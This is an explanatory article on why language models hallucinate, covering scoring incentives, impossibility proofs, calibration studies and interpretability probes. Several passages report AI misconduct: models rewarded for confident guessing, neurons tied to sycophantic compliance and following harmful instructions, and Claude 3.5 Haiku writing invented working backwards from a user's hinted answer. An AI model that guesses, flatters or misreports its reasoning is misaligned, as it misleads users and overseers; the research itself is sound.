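Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better policy. A model that knows none of 1,000 birthdays gains about three points by guessing and makes about 997 false statements.

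On a test that marks answers simply as right or wrong, a model that guesses whenever it is unsure scores higher than an otherwise identical model that always signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates. The guesser therefore ranks higher on the leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used evaluations mark answers this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

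The arithmetic is correct, and the researchers themselves call the proof trivial. They also claim that these tests shape how developers train models. This is plausible, since companies compete on the scores, but the researchers argue for it without measuring how much of the hallucination in released models results from it.

### Marks off for wrong answers

Their remedy is to penalise errors and to say so in the question. Each question would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c in its answer can then expect to score

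c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess that the model holds at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better to abstain and score 0. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, and answering is worthwhile. The same 60% guess is a good bet under a lenient threshold and a terrible one under a strict threshold:

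| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Some exams for people work like this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want developers to state the threshold because without it a model can't adjust its caution to suit the test, and no single model will be best for every purpose. They also want the penalties added to the tests that already dominate the leaderboards, since a separate hallucination test would do little if all the others still rewarded guessing.

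Varying the threshold t from question to question tests whether the model adjusts to it. If its confidence estimates are accurate, the model should abstain more often as t rises, and the answers it still gives should be right more often. The researchers call this behavioural calibration.

The remedy works only if the model has a usable estimate of its own confidence. The theory of scoring therefore weakens Marcus's argument without refuting it. It explains why a model would hallucinate even if it could tell a guess from a fact, but only experiments can show whether models can do this.

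### What "calibrated" means in the proof

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of the singleton argument that did not include questions or abstention. They show that a calibrated base model almost certainly hallucinates at a rate close to the share of facts that appear only once in its training text.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone's predictive keyboard should treat such a sentence as likely. But if a model makes up such sentences at random, nearly all of them are false. If half of the posts about who ate what, and where, appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should be wrong about half the time when it writes such a post.

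Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if it produces each kind of statement about as often as that kind occurs in natural text. In the usual sense, a model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that said "I don't know" about every obscure birthday would be badly calibrated in their sense, because people rarely write that, but it could still be perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model whose confidence matches its accuracy must hallucinate.

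In the example of the ten birthday statements, a program that only repeats statements it has seen never errs, but it says nothing about people outside the text, whereas about 30% of new text would concern them. Its δ is therefore about 30%, which cancels the singleton rate and leaves a minimum error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to broader claims, they describe a system that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

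Kalai and Vempala also warn that their result does not prove hallucination is inevitable. They see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that recur in the training text. Most book and article titles do recur, because many authors and indexes list them. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations at the time. Something other than singletons must have caused those, and they suggest that the models may have had too little capacity to store so many titles.

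They add that even an ideal, superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. If so, hallucination in a base model can't be evidence of low intelligence. But the theorem doesn't excuse invented birthdays in the products people use, because post-training has given those models a different goal.

### A question for every model to fail

A model that answers only from a database and a calculator is reliable but hardly general. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, consider models that try to answer everything. They imagine a formal world in which every question has exactly one correct answer that a computer could in principle work out. A model hallucinates if, however much training it has had, it gives something other than the correct answer to at least one question.

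Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List every possible model in the rows of a table, counting each stage of its training separately, and every possible question in the columns. Three models and three yes-or-no questions are enough to show the idea:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | yes | no |
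| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers along the diagonal, so model A is wrong about question 1, model B about question 2 and model C about question 3. The same method works for an endless list of models. If an answer can be any string of text, there is always another one to choose, so the correct answer to each question can be made to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. With this small change, every model is wrong infinitely often.

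*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as showing one of several limits that larger models can't overcome. It adds the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no computer can solve this problem in every case. If a model were wrong about only a finite number of programs, someone could list the right answers for those programs and use the model for the rest. This would solve the problem for every program, which is impossible, so the model must be wrong about infinitely many.

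Both proofs require the model to answer. Xu and colleagues concede that a model which never answers never hallucinates. To judge whether a program will ever stop, one could run it for an hour, report that it stopped if it did, and otherwise say "I don't know". This method never gives a false answer. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". They are right, but an incomplete answer isn't a false one, and every programmer sometimes has to say "I don't know" to this problem too.

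Xu and colleagues maintain that once a model answers even one question it hasn't seen, it will hallucinate "in some formal world". This may amount to little, since a calculator answers sums that appear in no database and so is also wrong in some formal world, namely one where 3 + 8 isn't 11. The proof establishes that for any given list of models, there is some set of correct answers on which they would all fail, but it leaves open whether the facts people ask about are anything like that set.

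A model can also fail on infinitely many questions without failing often. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and all the others wrongly fails on infinitely many questions, but on average it errs less than once per million questions asked. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that with enough correct training data, drawn from the same distribution as the questions, the probability of a hallucination can be made as low as one likes, even though the result of Xu and colleagues still holds.

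Their theorem doesn't provide a practical method, however. The model in the proof only memorises answers, so it needs data that cover almost every question anyone is likely to ask. The amount required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this. They aim to show that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, which people can improve, and not computability.

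The diagonal argument rules out too much to work as a disqualifier. The only fact about language models it uses is that a computer can run them, so it applies equally to the machine Marcus would like to see, with its "first-class" facts. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, it applies to people as well. Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, but neither can a brain. Anyone who uses these limits against language models in particular has to show that they don't apply to human thought.

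### Everything true and nothing false

Another group of proofs concerns what a learner can do with only true examples. In this field, a "language" is a set of strings, which you can think of as all the true statements. The learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is correct, and sees more and more examples from the correct one. It must then produce new strings that also belong to that language.

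Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that a learner can always eventually stop making errors, provided the candidate languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But their method narrows its output over time and may end up producing only a tiny part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that, for most interesting collections of candidate languages, a learner that generates text one token at a time can't both avoid errors and have what they call breadth, the ability to produce everything that is valid.

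A simple case shows the difficulty. Suppose that either every whole number is valid or exactly one is forbidden, and nobody tells the learner which. It sees a million valid examples, and 17 isn't among them. If it says 17, it may be saying the forbidden number, but if it avoids 17, it may be leaving out a valid one. More examples without 17 don't settle the question, because 17 could always appear next. The learner can eventually avoid the forbidden number by naming larger and larger numbers, but then it leaves out many valid ones.

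A single correction, that 17 is wrong, would tell the learner everything it needs. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that a learner given negative as well as positive examples can combine accuracy with breadth for every collection whose members can be numbered. They take this as support for post-training, in which people or automatic checks mark some of a model's answers as bad.

The conflict is also milder if the learner doesn't have to cover everything. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, cite a newer result that a learner can make only finitely many errors and still produce half of the language. Half is the best guarantee possible, because the learner isn't allowed to repeat the examples it receives, and these may make up the other half. Panigrahi and colleagues prove that for some uncountable collections, which are too large to number their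 members, errors must continue forever at some minimum rate. But the sets of strings that computer programs can define form a countable collection, so it isn't clear how relevant this result is to actual facts. A learner that covers half of the language on average may also still miss some topics. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), for some collections, a learner that stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large gaps in places.

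These results suggest that pretraining on more and better text won't end hallucination, since true examples alone don't show a model which other statements are false. They are weak evidence against general intelligence in language models. People can't state every truth either, and children learn from correction as well as example. It is normal for an intelligent being to leave many truths unstated, provided that it doesn't make things up instead.

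### One error in a hundred tokens

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a critic of language models, has an argument about length. Suppose that each token has a probability e of being wrong, independently of the others. An answer of n tokens is then entirely correct with a probability of

(1 − e)^n.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives the usual numbers for the argument, though it disputes the conclusion. With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is only 0.004%. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% brings it back to 37%, but an answer ten times as long would undo that gain. According to *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024), LeCun calls such models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes".

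Real models often write several correct pages, which they could rarely do if the formula described them. The formula fails partly because errors aren't independent. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) observes that when a model misreads an instruction early on, everything that depends on it tends to go wrong too. If 1% of all tokens are wrong but they all fall in one answer out of every hundred, 99% of the answers contain no errors, although the average error rate is the same as before.

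*Beyond Exponential Decay* puts more weight on differences between tokens. Most tokens are easy to get right, and only a few, such as the date in a sentence about a birthday, carry much risk. If an answer has 95 easy tokens with an error rate of 0.01% and five key tokens with a rate of 1%, it is correct about 94% of the time. But the accuracy is this high only because there are fewer errors overall than there would be if every token had a 1% error rate. If the five key tokens were wrong 20% of the time and the rest never, the average error rate would be 1% and only about a third of answers would be correct. The argument therefore depends on the number of risky tokens growing more slowly than the text, which is plausible for an essay that develops one idea but much less so for a list of 100 birthdays.

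Dependence between errors can also make matters worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple model in which each mistake stays in the text and makes later ones more likely. If the error rate starts at 1% and earlier mistakes raise it by 5% at each step, the rate at step 50 is 0.01 × 1.05^49, or about 11%. These values are only illustrative, and the paper didn't fit the model to data. The 2024 arithmetic experiments provide some evidence for the effect. Models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when they were given the correct earlier digits than when they had to produce those digits themselves. The paper suggests that a model that has started to make mistakes may continue as if making them were its task.

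LeCun's formula counts an answer as a failure if any token is wrong, even if the model later corrects the mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a more formal treatment of how quality declines with length, likewise assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. But models that work through a problem in writing sometimes go back and revise.

The same formula applies to people. A mathematician who makes a slip in 1% of her steps has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step proof without a slip. She publishes correct proofs because she checks them and finds most of the slips. Compounding error would count against a language model's general intelligence if the model couldn't find its own mistakes, but that inability is only an assumption of the formula.

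## Can a model tell what it knows from what it is making up?

Marcus's claim that language models don't know truth from falsehood could mean that nothing inside a model differs between a remembered fact and an invented one, that something differs but doesn't affect what the model writes, or that the model doesn't understand what the difference means. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. A car can detect low fuel and switch on a warning light without understanding that it is about to run out. Researchers have strong evidence that language models contain a signal that distinguishes remembered facts from invented ones, mixed evidence that models use it, and very little evidence that they understand it.

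### Asking a model to mark its own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested whether Anthropic's models could judge their own answers. The largest model had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and most of the models had no post-training, so they were quite unlike today's chatbots.

The researchers began with multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the model gave each lettered option. The largest model was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", its accuracy and calibration fell because it chose that option too rarely. This is a bad sign for avoiding hallucination, since choosing "none of the above" means rejecting several plausible answers without having a better one.

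Next, the model answered questions in its own words. The researchers then showed it each question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. Without examples in the prompt, it usually gave "true" a probability near 50%, which was little use. With 20 worked examples, its judgements became reasonably well calibrated, and the answers it rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question also improved its judgements on short answers.

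Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question, and if 20 were right, the model learned to predict a two-thirds chance of success. They measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

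| Type of question | Model trained on trivia only | Model trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

A model that had practised only on trivia could predict its successes at arithmetic very well, but was not much better than chance at predicting whether it would complete a story correctly. It was also often poorly calibrated on new types of question, mostly because it was underconfident.

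A model could make these predictions without self-knowledge if it had learned which questions are hard in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, and training on its own record helped a little. So the models had some information about themselves, but a sense of general difficulty may explain much of their success at prediction.

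The researchers also ran a quick experiment on models after post-training with human feedback. These models were very poorly calibrated, because this kind of training pushes probability towards whatever earns the most reward. But a single adjustment that evens out the probabilities largely fixed the calibration on three tests. For example, it turns a 99% preference between two options into about 86%, without changing which option comes first. Post-training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the information behind it, but the researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that no such adjustment could fix.

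### Stated confidence in recent models

People who use a chatbot rarely see its probabilities, so more recent studies ask models to state their confidence as a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 this way, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate.

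The size of the gap depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 59%, and all but the smallest were underconfident on easy science and reading questions. People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that confidence follows accuracy only loosely, so it falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones.

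Michael and colleagues also devised a test, LifeEval, for which they could calculate the right level of confidence. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the chance that this guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true chance. For guesses to within one year, the models stated a 34% chance on average, when the true figure was just under 10%. Over the whole test, confidence matched scores much more closely in models that reason at length before answering. Their average confidence was 53.5% and their average score 54.2%, whereas the other models averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%.

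LifeEval is weak evidence about invented birthdays, however. Nobody knows when a particular person will die, so the test measures how well a model estimates a probability, and a model could do that perfectly without ever noticing that it had forgotten a fact. In a more relevant test, the researchers showed models 2,000 answers, half deliberately false, and asked how likely each one was to be correct. The models tended to overestimate that likelihood.

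ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some concerned mathematics or the movement of objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The researchers scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence therefore scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The average over all questions is the Brier score, and lower is better.

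Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367, even though it was newer than several others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been calibrated overall and would have scored 0.827 × 0.173, or 0.143. Its real score was better, so its confidence must have been higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Part of this is easy, since it takes little self-knowledge to see that a question about a kiosk calls for a guess.

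A human volunteer, who had one minute per question and could use the internet, answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105. An equally accurate person who stated the same confidence every time would score 0.208. The volunteer's judgement of which answers to trust therefore improved the score by 0.103, compared with 0.040 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This was only one person, but the comparison suggests that the model's score depended more on its accuracy than on its ability to judge which of its answers were right.

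Small models are much worse at stating their confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters express nearly complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are right. The spread of their probabilities over possible next tokens is a much better guide to which answers are wrong. These models therefore contain information about their errors that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

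*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to make models use this information. The researchers estimated from a model's internal activity how likely its answer was to be right, then altered that activity so that the model's stated confidence would match that estimate. In every model they evaluated, this produced a much lower calibration error than asking the model for a number. The models had a better estimate available than the one they gave, but they stated it only after the researchers intervened.

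### Ten answers to one question

Researchers can also look for uncertainty without asking a model to judge itself. A model that has learned a fact should give the same answer each time it is asked, while one that is making something up will often give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure this variation in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

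Their method first samples several answers to the same question, normally ten. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model makes that judgement, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" end up together. Finally, it measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups, using a quantity called entropy:

SE = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the share of the answers in a group, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. (This is the simpler version of the method. The other version weights answers by the model's own probabilities, and the two perform about equally well.)

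Suppose somebody asks a model ten times when an obscure composer was born. Six answers say 1954 in various wordings, three say 1956 and one says 1961. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten say 1954 | 0 |
| Six say 1954, three say 1956, one says 1961 | 0.90 |
| Ten different years | 2.30 |

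The method depends on the grouping. Without it, ten different wordings of "1954" would count as ten different answers and score 2.30, even though the model gave the same answer every time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, meaning it ranked a correct answer as more trustworthy than an incorrect one about four times in five. Asking the model whether its answer was true, as Kadavath and colleagues had done, reached 0.698. Semantic entropy also did better than asking the model when both were tested on 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people.

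Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model makes consistently. If the composer was born in 1957 and the model answers 1954 all ten times, the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. The method can also group answers incorrectly. It treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers when a model gave both as a launch date.

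A model that writes one answer has no access to the other nine it might have written, so only someone who collects them can see how much they vary. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are better at knowing what they don't know than earlier work suggested, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know". But part of this signal is present in the model while it writes a single answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which simple classifiers predicted semantic entropy from a model's internal activity alone, with some loss of performance.

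### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The studies of internal activity that reveal most about hallucination concern names. A model computes a long list of numbers for each token it reads. A sparse autoencoder rewrites such a list as a combination of a few "features", many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate names a model knows from names it doesn't.

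They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four categories, some features responded almost exclusively to known names and others to unknown ones. For example, one was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

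To test whether these features affect the model's behavior or only accompany its ignorance, Ferrando and colleagues changed the features' strength while the chat version of Gemma 2 answered 100 questions about unknown names. Boosting the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline to answer almost every time, and removing its ability to produce that feature made it decline much less often. Boosting the "unknown" feature also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player, while boosting the "known" feature made it invent details about a player who didn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger model, and the boosts were about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that point in the network.

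These features were already present in the base model, before post-training. Models apparently learn to recognise names from ordinary text, and post-training then connects this ability to saying "I don't know". This is some of the best evidence against the claim that nothing in a model separates knowledge from invention, and it shows that the signal affects the model's answers.

Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how the connection can fail. Circuit tracing maps which features strengthen or suppress others as a model responds to a prompt, and researchers can check the map by suppressing a feature and observing what changes. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ordinary chat format activates "can't answer" features by default, and names activate "unknown name" features by default. When a prompt contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, other features suppress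 these defaults and the model answers.

A model can make up a fact about a person when it recognizes the name but doesn't know the fact. Suppose a physicist's name appears in hundreds of papers and her birthday in none of them. The name may be familiar enough to switch off the "can't answer" features that would otherwise stop the model from writing a date. If many hallucinations happen this way, the model does have a signal, but it tracks whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the particular fact. Familiarity is only a rough guide to that knowledge, and it is least reliable for people who are moderately well known.

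Ferrando and colleagues studied only small models and simple questions. Circuit tracing often fails to produce a satisfactory explanation, and the published examples are ones where it worked. Neither line of research shows what share of hallucinations in everyday use comes from this kind of misfire.

### Probes and "hallucination neurons"

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to flag invented details while the model is still writing. For training data, they had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations, and had Claude 4 Sonnet check each of these details by searching the web. On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the probe alone reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also slightly adjusted the model reached 0.90. A form of semantic entropy adapted to long text reached 0.71.

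The labels were imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the details they had not changed. The probes also detected wrong answers in mathematics, which they had not been trained on, so they had learned to detect something more general than invented names.

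Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model could also detect hallucinations in text by other models. They take this as a sign that probes find patterns common to all hallucinations. But the result raises the same difficulty as the quizmaster example. A probe that works on another model's text may be responding to the kind of claim that is often wrong, such as an exact date in an obscure court case, and not to whether the model it was trained on has learned the date. The probe would still be useful for warning users, but it would be weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

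In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal in individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. In six models, fewer than 0.1% of the neurons were enough to predict hallucinations. On trivia questions, a classifier that used only these neurons was right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The classifier usually also worked on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". It was right about 97% of the time on these questions in Llama-3.3-70B, but only 43% of the time in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than the random neurons.

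When Gao and colleagues then strengthened these neurons, the models became more likely to accept false premises, for example by describing the feathers of cats. They also tended to give up correct answers when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply with whatever the user seems to want, rather than falsehood as such. On this account, a model invents a birthday partly because the user asked for one.

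In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked these claims on two models with 4 billion parameters each. They could again predict hallucinations from a handful of neurons. For Gemma 3 4B, the AUROC was 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions from web searches. They kept only questions that the model got right in all ten tries or in none, which makes prediction easier.

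The causal effects were much smaller. Switching off the neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. The drop was statistically significant, but switching off the source of hallucinations might be expected to raise accuracy. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 neurons they had selected were strongly correlated with others they had not selected, so different neurons might have worked just as well. These models do seem to contain information about hallucination, but it looks doubtful that a few special neurons produce hallucinations.

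### Detectors that fail on new material

If models had a general sense of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others, but often it doesn't. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compares detectors that read models' internal activity, including those with the best published results on RAGTruth, a collection of errors in answers that models wrote from documents. None of them did better than chance on data unlike their training data. Flawed evaluations had also inflated some of the published results on RAGTruth itself.

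*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) offers an explanation for why probes fail to transfer between tasks. A probe relies on a direction in the model's activity, a combination of its internal numbers that tends to be higher for correct answers. The directions for different tasks are often at right angles, so a reading along one gives no information about the other. Probes did, however, transfer between three sets of questions that all asked for factual recall.

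*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four. They did poorly when the model was telling users what they wanted to hear and when it was told to play a dishonest person. In the dishonest role, the user expects false statements, so the test can show whether a probe responds to truth or to expectation. Many apparent lie detectors failed this test, but a single probe trained on all the types of data together did well on all of them.

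The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A probe trained on every type of data may combine several signals, each of which works for one kind of statement. A model could then have a fairly good signal for whether it recalls a fact and another for whether a calculation has gone wrong, but no single signal that works for every kind of statement. That would fit the experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, in which training on trivia helped much less with stories and code.

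This counts against the literal form of Marcus's claim, at least for factual recall. Several methods, tested on many models, distinguish correct from incorrect answers much better than chance, and some work before the model starts writing its answer. But none is close to perfect, and they are likely to miss popular misconceptions, which a model recalls the same way it recalls facts.

### What a model reports about itself

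Understanding one's own ignorance takes more than having a signal of it, or even acting on that signal. It presumably includes being able to report the signal correctly and explain why one is unsure. Ferrando and colleagues tested the simplest version of this by asking Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew a particular film or player. The model tended to answer "yes" even for unknown names. Changing the strength of its "known" and "unknown" features shifted these answers only slightly, although the same features could make it decline a question.

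A model's account of its reasoning can be false as well. In one of the circuit-tracing experiments, a user gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem whose last step was to multiply a number by 5, and suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote that the number was 0.8, as though it had calculated this from the problem. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. When the suggested result changed, the written working changed to match. With an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, the model calculated 8 and the suggestion made no difference. A reader who saw only the two written answers couldn't have told which calculation was genuine.

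This is directly relevant to hallucination, because the model in effect made up part of its own history. But the example is artificial, and it shows that a model can misreport its reasoning but not how often this happens.

On the other side, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* summarises research from 2026 which found that a model automatically computes its confidence while it answers, stores the result near the answer and retrieves it when asked. The stored result contains information beyond the token probabilities. If so, the model is, in this narrow sense, reporting something about itself rather than just producing a plausible number afterwards. Other researchers found circuits that inflate stated confidence when the answer is wrong, which may be why the report is often so poor.

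Whether a model hallucinates is a separate question from whether it must understand its own ignorance to be generally intelligent. A model that abstained at the right moments would avoid most invented birthdays, even if it explained its reasons for abstaining incorrectly. Anyone who still considered that model disqualified would need to argue that general intelligence requires accurate introspection, which is a much more demanding standard than sensitivity to truth.

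## How often do current models make things up, and can training lower the rate?

When developers train a model to abstain more often, it should lose mostly wrong answers if it can tell when it is guessing. If it can't, it should lose the same proportion of its right answers as of its wrong ones. Published results now cover enough models to test these predictions. Most of the results come from AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test on which GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% in 2025.

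### A test that deducts points for errors

Jackson and colleagues had an AI agent write the test's 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. A second language model grades the replies.

The Omniscience Index (Artificial Analysis, 2025) adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. This scoring matches a threshold of 50% in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues recommend, so a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident.

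All but three of the models in the first round gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with an index of 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly, according to *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder. Given its index, it must have answered about 31% wrongly.

The results for GPT-5.5 show how the measures fit together. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), the model has an accuracy of 57%, a record at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. That rate applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, so the share of all questions it answered wrongly was

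0.86 × 43% = 37%.

On the other 6% it abstained or gave a partly correct answer. That gives an index of 57 − 37 = 20, the figure Jackson and colleagues list on their leaderboard. GPT-5.5 made up slightly more than one answer in three, on questions the researchers chose because they are hard, but someone who reads "86%" without the definition could easily conclude that it makes up six in seven.

The same arithmetic can recover a missing accuracy figure. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% and an index of 26. Only an accuracy of about 46% fits both figures, because 36% of the remaining 54% is about 20%, and 46 − 20 = 26. In the table below, the hallucination rates and the first two models' shares of right answers are published figures, and the rest are calculated this way. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

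| Model (spring 2026) | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 36% | 70% |

For every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave two more right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 more wrong ones. If the two models had about the same knowledge, only about one in eight of GPT-5.5's extra answers was right. A model that followed the scoring rule and could estimate its confidence fairly well would have withheld nearly all of them.

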